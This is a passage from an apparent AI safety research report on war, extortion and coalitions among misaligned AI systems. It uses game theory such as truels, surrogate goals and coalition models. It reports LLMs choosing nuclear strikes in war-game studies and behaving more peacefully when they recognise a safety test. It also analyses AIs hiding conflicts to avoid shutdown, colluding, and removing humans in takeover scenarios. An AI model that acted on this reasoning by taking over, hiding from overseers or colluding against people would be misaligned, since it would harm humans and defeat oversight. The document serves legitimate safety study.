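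Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation, which is that models learn from writing on nuclear strategy that covers threats and resolve at length but includes little about how to back down or accept defeat. They also argue that such games provide evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. This limitation matters less when the question is how AI systems would behave.

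Two other studies offer evidence on whether models take bystanders into account. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its opponent without risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models to win and never mentioned civilians in the prompt. Even when the country was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In English, it launched in 8 per cent of the runs where it mentioned moral or human consequences in its reasoning and in 65 per cent of the others.

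*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured how civilian casualties and other factors affect language models' willingness to start a war. Twenty models made 12,800 judgements, rating their willingness from 0 to 100. High civilian casualties made them clearly less willing, but the chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20. Adding a sentence that told the models this was a test of alignment with human values cut their average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Civilian casualties then became the largest factor for 12 models, mainly because the chance of success counted for less. Models that recognise a safety test may therefore appear more peaceful than they would be in use.

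In all these studies, the models acted for countries on a researcher's instructions. None was pursuing a misaligned goal or had anything to lose, so the results can't show how often A and B would fight or which weapons they would use. The results are more informative about AI systems that advise or command a state's armed forces. The people in charge of such systems may be able to reduce the danger. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple measures, which users could take without technical skill, substantially reduced escalation. Such measures would help much less against a system that secretly wanted a war.

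### What might limit the damage

A system that expects to win may want to keep the infrastructure intact. Suppose the power grid is worth 0.1 to whoever wins. By wrecking it, a side with a 0.6 chance of victory loses 0.06 on average, while a side with a 0.1 chance loses only 0.01. A side that is losing therefore has much less reason to hold back. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 escalated most when a deadline made defeat look certain. A winner would also protect only what it could use, such as power stations and chip factories, but not necessarily farms or hospitals.

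The fighting might also stay digital. A and B could steal each other's passwords, delete each other's copies and seize each other's accounts, and people might notice only slow websites. This is most plausible early on, before either system controls weapons or robots. Keeping the fighting digital would protect people only if the computers under attack were separate from those that run water, power and transport, because a cyberattack on a power grid can cause a blackout just as bombing it can. The losing side would also have to accept defeat without calling on a host state's army.

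A limited clash could even help people by alerting them in time that A and B had goals nobody intended and were prepared to use force to pursue them. Suppose people hold 50 and have an even chance of losing it all to a later takeover. A clash that destroys 5 would be worth the damage if the alarm raised their chance of keeping the remaining 45 above about 56 per cent. A war that destroys 30 would leave them worse off even if the warning made them perfectly safe afterwards, because they would have 20, which is less than the 25 they could expect without the war.

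The warning is useful only if people notice the clash, understand it and can still act on it. A and B would both have reason to hide it, because people who found out might shut them down. People might also blame the wrong party. In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was an accident. Similarly, a government whose power grid failed might mistake sabotage by an AI system for an attack by another country, and go to war over it. People would have no time to act in a flash war, and they could not act on a warning if they had already lost control.

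Measures to reduce conflict could do harm if they stopped only small clashes while people can still respond, because large wars would remain possible and people would have less warning of them.

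## Threats, extortion and suffering

Extortion between AI systems can make people suffer on purpose, whereas most of the harm that a war between the systems would do to people is a side effect. The extorting system threatens a harm it would not otherwise inflict in order to obtain a concession, and the threat works best when the target badly wants to prevent that harm.

### How a threat comes to be carried out

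Suppose A wants some of B's data centres, which are worth 10 to each of them. A tells B that it will wreck equipment worth 30 to B unless B hands them over. The wrecking would cost A 2 and bring it nothing. B loses 10 by giving in, so it should refuse unless it sees more than a one-in-three chance that A will do what it says. (These numbers, like the others in this section's examples of A and B, are made up.)

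Once B has refused, A would do better to drop the threat and save the 2. B can see this, so A has to bind itself in advance. It could set up a sub-agent with instructions that B can inspect and A can no longer change, or it could rely on a reputation that it would lose by backing down. The law restricts such devices among people, but there may be nobody to restrict A. Clifton points out, for example, that a human threatener usually can't publicly ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat.

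B may refuse even when A has committed to carrying out its threat. B might doubt the commitment, or expect that giving in once would invite more demands. It might also have committed to refusing all threats, hoping to deter A from making any. This works only if A learns of B's commitment before making its own. Otherwise, neither side can back down, and A carries out the threat.

Both sides therefore have a reason to commit first, which Clifton discusses as a commitment race. He compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Clifton leaves open whether transparency would help. Close monitoring could reveal a doomsday device before anyone finishes it, but transparency could also encourage commitments, because a driver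 has less reason to throw out the wheel if nobody can see it happen.

A can gain from making threats even if B rarely gives in. With the numbers above, A gains on average if B gives in more than one time in six. If B gave in one time in five, A would still gain, and it would carry out four of every five threats. If A lost only 0.5 by doing the harm, it would gain if B gave in more than one time in 21. Carried-out threats are therefore more common when the threatener loses little by doing the harm.

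### Why would anyone suffer?

B has only lost equipment so far. A threatener targets what the other side values, so if A and B care only about computing power, neither can gain a concession by tormenting people. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, raised a similar doubt when the Center on Long-Term Risk announced its research agenda on conflict. The reviewer would be surprised if an AI system without moral concerns found human suffering useful, as opposed to human absence, but called conflict and carried-out threats the most plausible way for that to happen.

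The Center's announcement describes the danger as threats "against altruistic values", which may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. When A and B are both indifferent to people, neither has altruistic values to threaten, so the objection succeeds. Preventing extortion between them then mainly protects equipment and whatever people happen to depend on, and the extortion would cause suffering only if a further condition held.

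B may care about people a little. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), considers it possible that some misaligned systems would have values that overlap with ours or would partly care about humanity. This would give B a reason to protect people, but it would also give A a reason to take them hostage. A wants to threaten the harm with the highest ratio of B's loss to A's own. Suppose that if A wrecks B's equipment, A loses 2 and B loses 30, a ratio of 15. Suppose also that B minds the torment of a captive town only as much as a loss of 5, but A loses just 0.1 by inflicting it. That ratio is 50, so people would be the better hostages even though B cares far more about its equipment. A can also add more towns if it wants a larger concession.

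A system with a trace of human values could therefore be more dangerous to people than one with none. In the comments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's announcement, a researcher gave a related reason for caution about some alignment work: attempts to align AI with human values might end in very bad "near misses".

A could also threaten people directly, or threaten an aligned system that protects them. Such threats could work even if B cares nothing about people. They do require that someone who cares about people has something A wants, so they are most dangerous while control is contested. Once people have nothing left to concede and no aligned system remains, A has nobody to extort in this way. Peace between A and B would not prevent these threats, because B is not a party to them. Better tools for making commitments could even make A's threats against people more convincing. How people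 and their own AI systems respond to threats matters more here than relations between A and B.

Spite can lead a system to cause suffering even when it isn't seeking a concession. Finnveden notes that human sadism is a precedent for such preferences arising naturally, and DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, suggests that selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful could also make AI agents vengeful. If system A is spiteful only towards system B, B's losses will satisfy it, and those losses need not involve any sentient being. But if A's spite extends to everyone who has preferences, people are at risk, because A might prefer harming them to any deal on offer.

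The victims could be digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. Some theories of consciousness imply that such minds can suffer, though DiGiovanni notes that philosophers dispute this. If they can, A could create as many victims as its hardware allows, even after all humans had died. A would still need a target that cared about their suffering. This could be an aligned system that had outlived its makers, or B itself, if B cared about what its own copies felt.

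Digital minds could also suffer without any threat. DiGiovanni's examples include minds exploited for the large computations an interstellar civilisation might need, and detailed simulations of evolution. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's announcement argued that it would be an s-risk if an intergalactic civilisation spent even 0.01 per cent of its resources on programs that suffer. Peace between A and B would not stop them from running such programs, and might leave them more resources to do so. The simulated war that could replace a real one might also contain minds that suffer, if the simulation were detailed enough.

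The remaining possible targets are alien civilisations. If A expanded far enough into space, it might meet one that cared about suffering, and it could threaten to create some. Finnveden expects that a fraction of aliens, possibly a small one, would have values that overlap significantly with ours. Extortion would also require such a civilisation to be within A's reach and to own something A wanted, and nobody has evidence on either point.

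Except in cases of spite, or where suffering is useful in itself, each of these routes requires someone who cares about the victims and still has something to lose. Extortion is therefore most likely to cause suffering in a partly aligned world, where systems with some humane values share power with ruthless ones. If alignment failed completely and every surviving system were indifferent to the victims, there would be much less reason to worry that threats between them would cause suffering.

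### Who benefits after alignment fails

The Center on Long-Term Risk is interested in conflict among misaligned systems because it believes that suffering on the scale of an s-risk would be worse than extinction. A future without people could contain little suffering or an enormous amount, so some outcomes of failed alignment would be worse than others. An AI system that defeated its rivals would have reason to stop anyone, including its own successors, from changing its goals. DiGiovanni argues that what the system was willing to do to others could then stay the same for a very long time. People would have to influence that willingness before then, if they can influence it at all.

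Finnveden lists who might gain if misaligned AI systems had dispositions that led to better interactions, by which he means interactions that leave others better off by their own lights:

- Humans come first. There may be a period when misaligned systems have escaped control and could plausibly take over, but people still have a fighting chance. A compromise could then leave both sides better off than fighting.
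- Aliens are next, because some may share many of our values. Finnveden includes civilisations too distant to contact. He cites an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds, on which an agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too.
- Other misaligned AI systems on Earth are last, and Finnveden thinks the case for caring about their values is weaker. The exceptions are systems whose values overlap with ours or that partly care about humanity, and cases where evidential cooperation gives people a reason to care.

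This ranking affects how to count the gains from peace. In the first table of this report's example, A and B each gain 15 by settling instead of fighting. Someone who gives no weight to either system's goals should ignore this combined gain of 30 and consider only the effects on people and anyone else who can suffer.

How much weight to give suffering is a moral question, and the answer affects which projects should take priority. Let an empty future have a value of 0, a flourishing future 1, and an s-risk −*w*. Suppose one project has a 1 per cent chance of turning an empty future into a flourishing one, and another has a 0.01 per cent chance of turning an s-risk into an empty future. The second project is better if *w* is above 100. On views that give suffering absolute priority over flourishing, the second project is always better.

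DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which limits how much their probability can be reduced. But few people work on them, so the best opportunities may still be available. The Alignment Newsletter's reviewer concluded that the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda makes sense if s-risks are far worse than extinction, but that other technical safety research is likely to do more good if they are merely worse.

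DiGiovanni also argues that preventing suffering is a comparatively safe choice for people who are unsure which moral view is right, because severe suffering is bad on most views, while views differ on what makes a future good. The usual reply is that people should prevent extinction first, so that humanity survives to decide what matters. DiGiovanni answers that if AI agents permanently disempower people, they lose that choice even if they survive.

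Someone who cares only about human survival has a reason to prevent war and extortion while people are alive, because either could kill them, but that reason disappears once everyone has died. They must also prefer a future in which an AI keeps people alive as hostages over one in which everyone is dead. Anyone who rejects that preference cares about more than survival, and has some reason to care about suffering after people are gone as well.

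Another argument offers more hope to those who care about human survival, though it applies only while people are still alive. Finnveden points out that our solar system holds a negligible share of the resources an AI system could eventually reach. A system that cared about all of those resources could leave people a small utopia while giving up almost nothing. He thinks it reasonably likely that trade with distant civilisations would lead to this, and more likely if the system is good at dealing with others. So even someone who expects A to take over might want it to be a good trading partner. The argument depends on distant civilisations that want humans to survive and have something to offer in return.

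### Surrogate goals

If people might become hostages, it would help to give threateners another target. A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that others threaten that goal instead of what the agent originally cared about. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of research on the subject, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

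*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and she is as likely to get her way as before. If the agent refuses, she burns $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

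B could protect people in the same way. It would come to care as much about A wasting some of its own computing time as about the torment of the captive town, provided that both used the same amount of A's resources. A would keep the bargaining power it would lose if B swore never to give in to threats, so it would be less likely to resist the change. A spiteful system would be harder to satisfy, because it would lose the pleasure of doing real harm.

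Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Ordinary agreements often lack this property. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, observe that each player in Chicken may expect the other to swerve, in which case neither will accept a coin toss to decide who drives on. Each player also has a reason to feign this confidence.

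*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how to get around this. In its example, two countries claim a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a delegate who can demand it or hold back. If both delegates demand it, the countries' armies fight a devastating war. In the safe version, both countries leave their armies at home and send only their leaders, but instruct the delegates to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were that war.

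| What the delegates do | Original game | What the delegates count in the safe version | What the countries get in the safe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates see the same payoffs in both versions, so they should behave the same way in both. Whatever they do, neither country is worse off in the safe version, and both gain 4 if the delegates clash. The countries don't have to predict how often that will happen. If each delegate made the demand a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of the game, they would clash one time in 16, and the safe version would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

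### Conditions and the problem of credibility

This solution requires that both countries can see each other's instructions and that the instructions bind the delegates. Each country must also make its instruction depend on the other giving a matching one. Otherwise one could bring its army against an unarmed rival, which is worth 5 to the attacker and −5 to the victim. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that delegates ignore options that are always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They warn that the first assumption generally fails if the delegates can make further commitments of their own, as advanced AI systems might.

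DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when self-interested players would choose such an arrangement in an open-source game, where programs can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, the third is worth 1 to both, and failing to agree is worth nothing. If each assistant insists on its preferred slot, both get nothing. A renegotiating program also insists at first, but if the demands clash and the other program is willing, both switch to the third slot.

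DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to a certain point. That point gives each side the least it could get from any efficient outcome, which here is 1. Their assumptions include that the players read each other's programs accurately and expect no punishment for being willing to renegotiate. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites the other side to bargain harder.

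This problem has a more general form. If A knows that a clash will be harmless, it may demand more than it otherwise would, so B will join the arrangement only if it can trust A not to. The two may also disagree about which safe arrangement to adopt, since some favour A and others B. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe arrangement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size they studied. Letting players commit to pay each other made safe arrangements available much more often, but it also tended to make choosing between them harder.

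Another difficulty with a surrogate goal is that the threatener must believe it is genuine. Suppose A gains 10 if B gives in to a threat, and loses 2 if B refuses and A carries it out. If B gives in to half of A's ordinary threats, each is worth 4 to A on average. Now suppose A sees a 90 per cent chance that B's surrogate goal is genuine. If it is, B responds to threats against it as it does to ordinary threats, and if not, A expects B to ignore them. A surrogate threat is then worth only 3.4, so A threatens the people B cares about instead. A would prefer the surrogate threat only if it lost less than about 0.9 by carrying it out. If A's confidence fell to 80 per cent, a surrogate threat would be no better than an ordinary one even if A lost nothing by carrying it out.

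The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests, roughly, compensating the threatener by having the target take surrogate threats that require few resources as seriously as ordinary threats that require more. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss another remedy, in which the target gives in less often to ordinary threats. But some threateners might ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence, and the target would then refuse threats it should have given in to.

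A could also ask for evidence that is easier to supply than B's whole source code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. In one scheme, described by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the players first commit to real actions that depend on the result of symbolic moves, then reveal those moves simultaneously. A can then see whether B did what it promised. This protects A only if A can still punish B for cheating, which may not be possible if they are competing for control of the world.

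The first experiments tested only the target's side. Oesterheld and colleagues gave language models 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now old. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Fine-tuning and a three-prompt procedure both worked much better. In the procedure, the first prompt detected a surrogate threat, the second rewrote it as an ordinary one, and the third asked for a response without showing the original.

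Oesterheld and colleagues separated the prompts partly because a model that knew no real harm would follow might be less willing to give in. A rival would worry that B might be less willing for the same reason. The three-prompt method also had the smallest side effects. When models could stop money from being burned and no threat was involved, the method changed their behaviour by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning. No threatener in these tests had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal.

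The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. The center still works on these improvements because early mistakes could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

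These arrangements are also "safe" only for the parties that make them. People may benefit if A burns money instead of hurting them, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that a surrogate threat may spare a third player whom the ordinary threat would have drawn in. But the definition doesn't require that anyone else benefit. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half the say, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their safe alternative is for both to attempt a takeover without the device. Both systems prefer that to the device. People probably would too, but they would still face two attempted takeovers.

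## When a weak third party gains from the rivalry of the strong

One argument for rivalry is that two strong parties that fear each other may leave a weaker one alone. A puzzle from game theory and a model of politics without enforceable laws make this argument precise enough to check. In both, the weak party can lose its protection if the strong parties make a binding promise to each other.

### The three-way duel

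A truel is a duel among three players, only one of whom can win. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces it to a 1946 puzzle book. As before, A and B are the two AI systems, and C stands for people. A shot is an attempt to permanently disable another party. C hits with probability 1/4, B with probability 1/2, and A never misses. They shoot in the order C, B, A until one is left, and all three know these probabilities. C may miss on purpose, which represents people staying out of the fight.

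Suppose all three are alive on A's turn. If A eliminates B, it then faces a shot from C, which it survives with probability 0.75. If A eliminates C, it faces a shot from B, which it survives with probability 0.5. A therefore shoots B. B can foresee this, so its only hope is to shoot A first. Neither A nor B has any reason to aim at C while the other is alive.

Suppose C begins by missing on purpose. Half the time, B then hits A, and C has the first shot in a duel with B. In a duel, a player who shoots first with accuracy *x* against an opponent with accuracy *y* wins with probability

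*x*/(*x* + *y* − *xy*)

which is 0.25/0.625, or 0.4, for C. The other half of the time, B misses, A eliminates B, and C gets one shot at A. The chances of winning are therefore:

- C: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325
- B: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- A: 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

C is half as accurate as B but more likely to win. C would do worse by joining in. Firing at A would lower C's overall chance of winning to 0.294, because a hit would give B the first shot in its duel with C. Firing at B would lower it to 0.244, because a hit would leave C facing A, which never misses.

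C's protection lasts only until A or B is eliminated. C must then beat the survivor, so it still loses about two games in three. If C's accuracy were 0.05 instead of 0.25, it would win only 7 per cent of the time, and at 0.01 it would win 1.5 per cent. People too weak to harm the surviving AI system would gain some time from the rivalry but very little chance of winning.

### A pact against the weakest

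In this report's variant of the puzzle, A and B make a binding pact to shoot at C until C is eliminated, and only then at each other. The figures for this variant are the report's own calculations.

C no longer gains by missing on purpose, because A will eliminate it in the first round even if B misses. C can win only by hitting A immediately, which it does a quarter of the time. B then shoots first in the duel with C, and C wins that duel with probability 0.2. C's overall chance of winning is therefore 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05.

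If C misses A, B fires at C. If B hits, A eliminates B and wins. If B misses, A eliminates C as agreed, and B has one shot at A before A eliminates B too. B's chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3875, and A wins the rest of the time.

| | C (people) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| A and B bound to shoot C first | 0.05 | 0.3875 | 0.5625 |

A and B both gain from the pact, but each would do better by breaking it on its own turn. Once C has missed, B wins a quarter of the time if it keeps its word, and at least 30 per cent of the time if it fires at A instead, even if A retaliates. If B keeps its word and misses, A wins half the time by shooting C as promised and three-quarters of the time by shooting B. The pact therefore requires a credible commitment from both.

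B's gain also depends on how C reacts. More than half of B's chance under the pact comes from games in which C hits A. Suppose C could commit, before A and B made any agreement, to hold its fire while both were alive. The pact would then give B a chance of only 0.25, less than the 0.30 it has without the pact, so B would refuse to join. Commitment can also protect the weak party, if that party can commit early and the others believe it.

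Another version of the game shows the same pattern. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral pick the next shooter at random and give the players accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. When everyone aims at the strongest opponent, the weakest player wins 36.2 per cent of the time and the strongest only 29 per cent. If the two better shots both aim at the weakest, its chance of winning falls to 8.5 per cent, while the strongest player's rises to 43.4 per cent and the middle player's to 48.1 per cent. But each of the two could then do better by turning on its partner, and Amengual and Toral rule out pacts, so the weakest player keeps its advantage in their analysis.

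### When the weakest player does well

The weakest player's advantage does not depend on a particular order of play. Ferguson gives two examples with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. In one, the players take turns in an order drawn by lot, and the weakest wins 48 per cent of the time by holding its fire until one opponent is gone. In the other, which the economist Martin Shubik published in 1954, each shooter is picked at random. The weakest then does better by firing at the strongest, and wins 37 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the strongest. Kilgour (1971) found in *The simultaneous truel* that the worst shot often has the best chance even when all three fire at once.

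Staying out of the fight often helps the weak party. *Truels and strategies for survival* (Dorraki, Allison and Abbott, 2019) simulated three-way duels in which one player never missed and the accuracy of the other two varied. The weakest player was the most likely to win over a much wider range of accuracies when it fired into the air than when it aimed at the strongest. The range was narrow when it chose between its opponents at random.

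A player who is far stronger than its two rivals usually wins even when both aim at it. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias (2024), in *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*, proved that if three players have different accuracies and must fire on every turn, each does best to aim at its strongest opponent. Yet a player with an accuracy of 0.9 wins between 62 and 86 per cent of the time against opponents with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.1, depending on who starts.

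Amengual and Toral also considered a league in which players of every accuracy meet in all possible groups of three. When each shooter is chosen at random, players who never miss win the most games. So the weakest player often has an advantage, but not always. The advantage is greatest when the two stronger players are a serious danger to each other.

Adding players can help or harm the weakest. Amengual and Toral simulated games in which four players always aimed at their strongest opponent, and the best shots tended to be eliminated first. But with four players, aiming at the strongest is not always the best strategy. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias give an example in which two players never miss and the other two hit with probability 0.7 and 0.5. The player who hits with probability 0.7 moves first, and its best target is the weakest player.

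This is because the player with a 0.7 chance of hitting wants the weakest player's protected position. If it eliminated one of the perfect shots, the other would shoot it next, but once the weakest player is gone, the two perfect shots turn on each other and leave it alone. It wins 66 per cent of the time, and the weakest wins 11 per cent. In a world with three AI systems, the least powerful of them might likewise be the greatest threat to people.

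These results assume that the strong players work out whom to fear. In 2024, some language models were much better at this than others. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, had ten copies of a model play a shooting game of this kind and scored them on how often they aimed at the strongest opponent. Llama 3.1 405B scored 93 out of 100, and GPT-3.5 scored 29. Both models are now old, and much more capable systems would probably find the logic easy.

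### Collusion without a contract

The strong players can sometimes cooperate without a binding commitment. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium in which the strongest player, a perfect shot, has the best chance of surviving. The two stronger players act before the weakest, and neither shoots. If the weakest didn't shoot either, the game would end and all three would get nothing, so it has to shoot at someone.

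The strongest player benefits whenever the weakest shoots at the middle one. Each player's actions depend on what the others did earlier. For example, the strongest holds its fire only as long as the middle player has not shot at it. Neither of the stronger players can gain by abandoning this plan, so they do not need a contract.

This equilibrium requires that order of play and the rule that everyone loses if nobody fires. Even then, the usual outcome, in which the two strong players shoot at each other, is also an equilibrium. The result still weakens the case for relying on rivalry, because it shows that the strong may learn to spare each other even when they cannot enforce a promise. In this game they force the weakest player into a fight it would have preferred to avoid, though they do not attack it themselves.

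Enforceable agreements can also save everyone. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) studies three players who never miss, want above all to survive, and then want as few others as possible to survive. If they fire simultaneously over two or more rounds and cannot enforce agreements, all three die. If they can enforce agreements, an agreement not to fire can be stable. Two players who plotted against the third could not be sure that both would live, because the third could fire at the same moment.

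If the players instead take turns and there is only one round, the only stable agreement lets the first player and whichever opponent it prefers survive, while the other opponent dies. This is because the first player can kill its victim before the victim has a turn. Whether enforceable agreements protect people may therefore depend on whether people could still strike back at systems that attacked them.

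### Coalitions that turn on their own members

In a truel, A and B must eventually fight, so any pact between them is temporary. AI systems might instead remove people and then share the world indefinitely. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) modelled this kind of bargain in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, which studies politics where no institution can enforce a deal, such as in the inner circle of a dictatorship.

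Each party in the model has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the total can remove everyone else, and those who remain share the prize in proportion to their power. The winners can then do the same to one another. No party can promise not to, and removal is permanent, so each party has to consider what its allies will do after they win.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it both holds more than half of the coalition's power and is itself self-enforcing. A single party is always self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to turn on it.

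Suppose people have a power of 3, B has 4 and A has 5. The total is 12, and any two of them could remove the third. But the stronger member of that pair could then remove its partner. If B helped A remove people, for example, A would have 5 against B's 4. People would run the same risk by joining either system. No pair is stable, so all three survive, and people keep a quarter of the prize.

People are safe here because B needs them. B and people have a combined power of 7 against A's 5, which is enough to stop A from taking over. B therefore has a selfish reason to want people to stay powerful. The protection disappears if people's power falls below 1, the gap between A and B, because A would then have more than half of the total and could remove everyone else. As A pulls further ahead of B, people need more power to keep the balance.

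Disunity among people can have the same effect as weakness. Suppose people split into two rival groups with a power of 1.5 each. A, B and one of the groups would form a self-enforcing coalition, because 1.5 is more than the gap between A and B. Together they would remove the other group.

### What happens if the strong can bind themselves

The model does not let A and B bind themselves never to turn on each other. This report adds that possibility, and the other variations on the numbers in this part are also this report's own. The table shows each party's share of the prize if different pairs could make such a promise and removed the party left out.

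| Who remains | People (3) | B (4) | A (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, with no binding promises | 25% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| A and B, bound to each other | 0 | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| People and B, bound to each other | 42.9% | 57.1% | 0 |
| People and A, bound to each other | 37.5% | 0 | 62.5% |

If A and B can make binding promises but people cannot, A and B both gain by removing people. Only A's promise matters, since B is too weak to remove A. People therefore lose their protection once A, the strongest system, credibly promises not to remove B.

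If everyone can make binding promises, people become an attractive ally. People and B would each get their largest share by allying with each other, so they would remove A. This result assumes that allies share in proportion to their power. If they could bargain over shares, A could offer B a better deal, people could respond with another, and the model would not determine who was left out. People would still have something to bargain with, though. This supports the view of Critch and Krueger that ways for AI systems to coordinate are safer if humans can take part too.

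A and B may not need a promise if defence is easier than attack. Suppose a group needs at least 60 per cent of the total power to remove the others, instead of just over half. A has only 56 per cent of the power it shares with B, so it could not remove B after a joint victory. Together they have 75 per cent of the original total, which is enough to remove people. Their alliance is now self-enforcing, so people lose their protection. The same would happen under the original rule if A and B were exactly equal in power, because neither would have more than half of their combined power.

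An experiment with human players supports the idea that people avoid allies who are too strong. In *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021), one strong player and three weaker ones could win a prize by forming a majority coalition. In some games, the players made a binding agreement on the coalition and the division of the prize at the same time. In others, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize later. That division needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes, so a player with more than twice a partner's votes could keep everything.

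When agreements were binding, giving the strong player more votes did not significantly change how often it was in the winning coalition. When the players divided the money only after forming a coalition, a player strong enough to dictate the division was included significantly less often and earned less on average. Letting the players discuss the division beforehand did not solve the problem. The weaker players seem to have feared what B fears from A, and a binding agreement removed that fear. However, only money was at stake, and a party left out of a coalition lost only its share. Whether real AI systems could make promises binding enough to have the same effect remains an open question.

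### When the AI systems can balance each other without people

With more AI systems, people may become dispensable. Suppose people have a power of 2 and three AI systems have 4, 7 and 10. A group needs more than half of the total, 11.5, to win. The system with 10 could win together with any one of the others, but it would then remove its partner. People could win with the systems that have 4 and 7, but the system with 7 would hold more than half of that group's power and would take over.

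The three AI systems, by contrast, have a combined power of 21, and the strongest has less than half of it. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The coalition of all three is therefore self-enforcing, like the coalition of 3, 4 and 5. It has more than enough power to win, so the systems remove people and then leave one another alone, without needing a binding promise.

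Now suppose people have a power of 3 and the AI systems have 4, 5 and 10. The system with 10 is stronger than the other two together, so they need people to hold it in check. People and the two weaker systems have a combined power of 12, more than half of the total 22. They form a self-enforcing coalition and remove the strongest system. If that system had a power of 13, it would have more than half of the total and would rule alone.

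These examples differ in whether the AI systems can balance one another without people. Systems with strengths of 4, 7 and 10 can, because the two weaker ones are together stronger than the third, but systems with strengths of 4, 5 and 10 cannot. In this model, a world with several evenly matched AI systems can be more dangerous for people than one with a clear leader, even though it may look safer.

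### Where the models mislead

Only one player can win a truel, so it leaves out the outcome people would like best, a peace that spares them, like the one in this report's first table. It compares rivalry only with a pact against people. A truel can therefore show that people should fear such a pact, but not that they should want A and B to fight.

Both models also omit collateral damage. In a truel, a shot either hits its target or hits nothing, so C can wait safely while A and B fire at each other. In the coalition model, parties 3, 4 and 5 never fight because each can foresee what would follow from an attack. That peace requires rivalry and distrust but not war, so it supports keeping AI systems apart more than it supports setting them against each other.

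The coalition model assumes that everyone looks ahead. If B accepted A's offer without thinking about what A would do next, the two would remove people first, and A would remove B soon afterwards. People would lose their protection through B's mistake, even though A never made a credible promise.

Both models also keep the parties' strengths fixed, whereas AI systems may improve quickly. If A grew from 5 to 7.5 while people stayed at 3 and B at 4, A would have more than half of the total and would rule alone. People and B could foresee this and remove A while it still had only 5. But B would then have 4 against people's 3 and could remove them next. Unless B could bind itself not to do this, people would only be choosing which system took over.

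## Whether misaligned AI systems would combine against people

In the coalition model, people lose their protection once the strongest AI system can credibly promise not to turn on its partner. Researchers disagree about whether real systems would ever make such an agreement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI systems to collude once they are clever enough to matter. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a city where a few children nominally govern feuding sociopaths. The children can pay any sociopath who informs on the rest, but this works only until the sociopaths can simply take the money.

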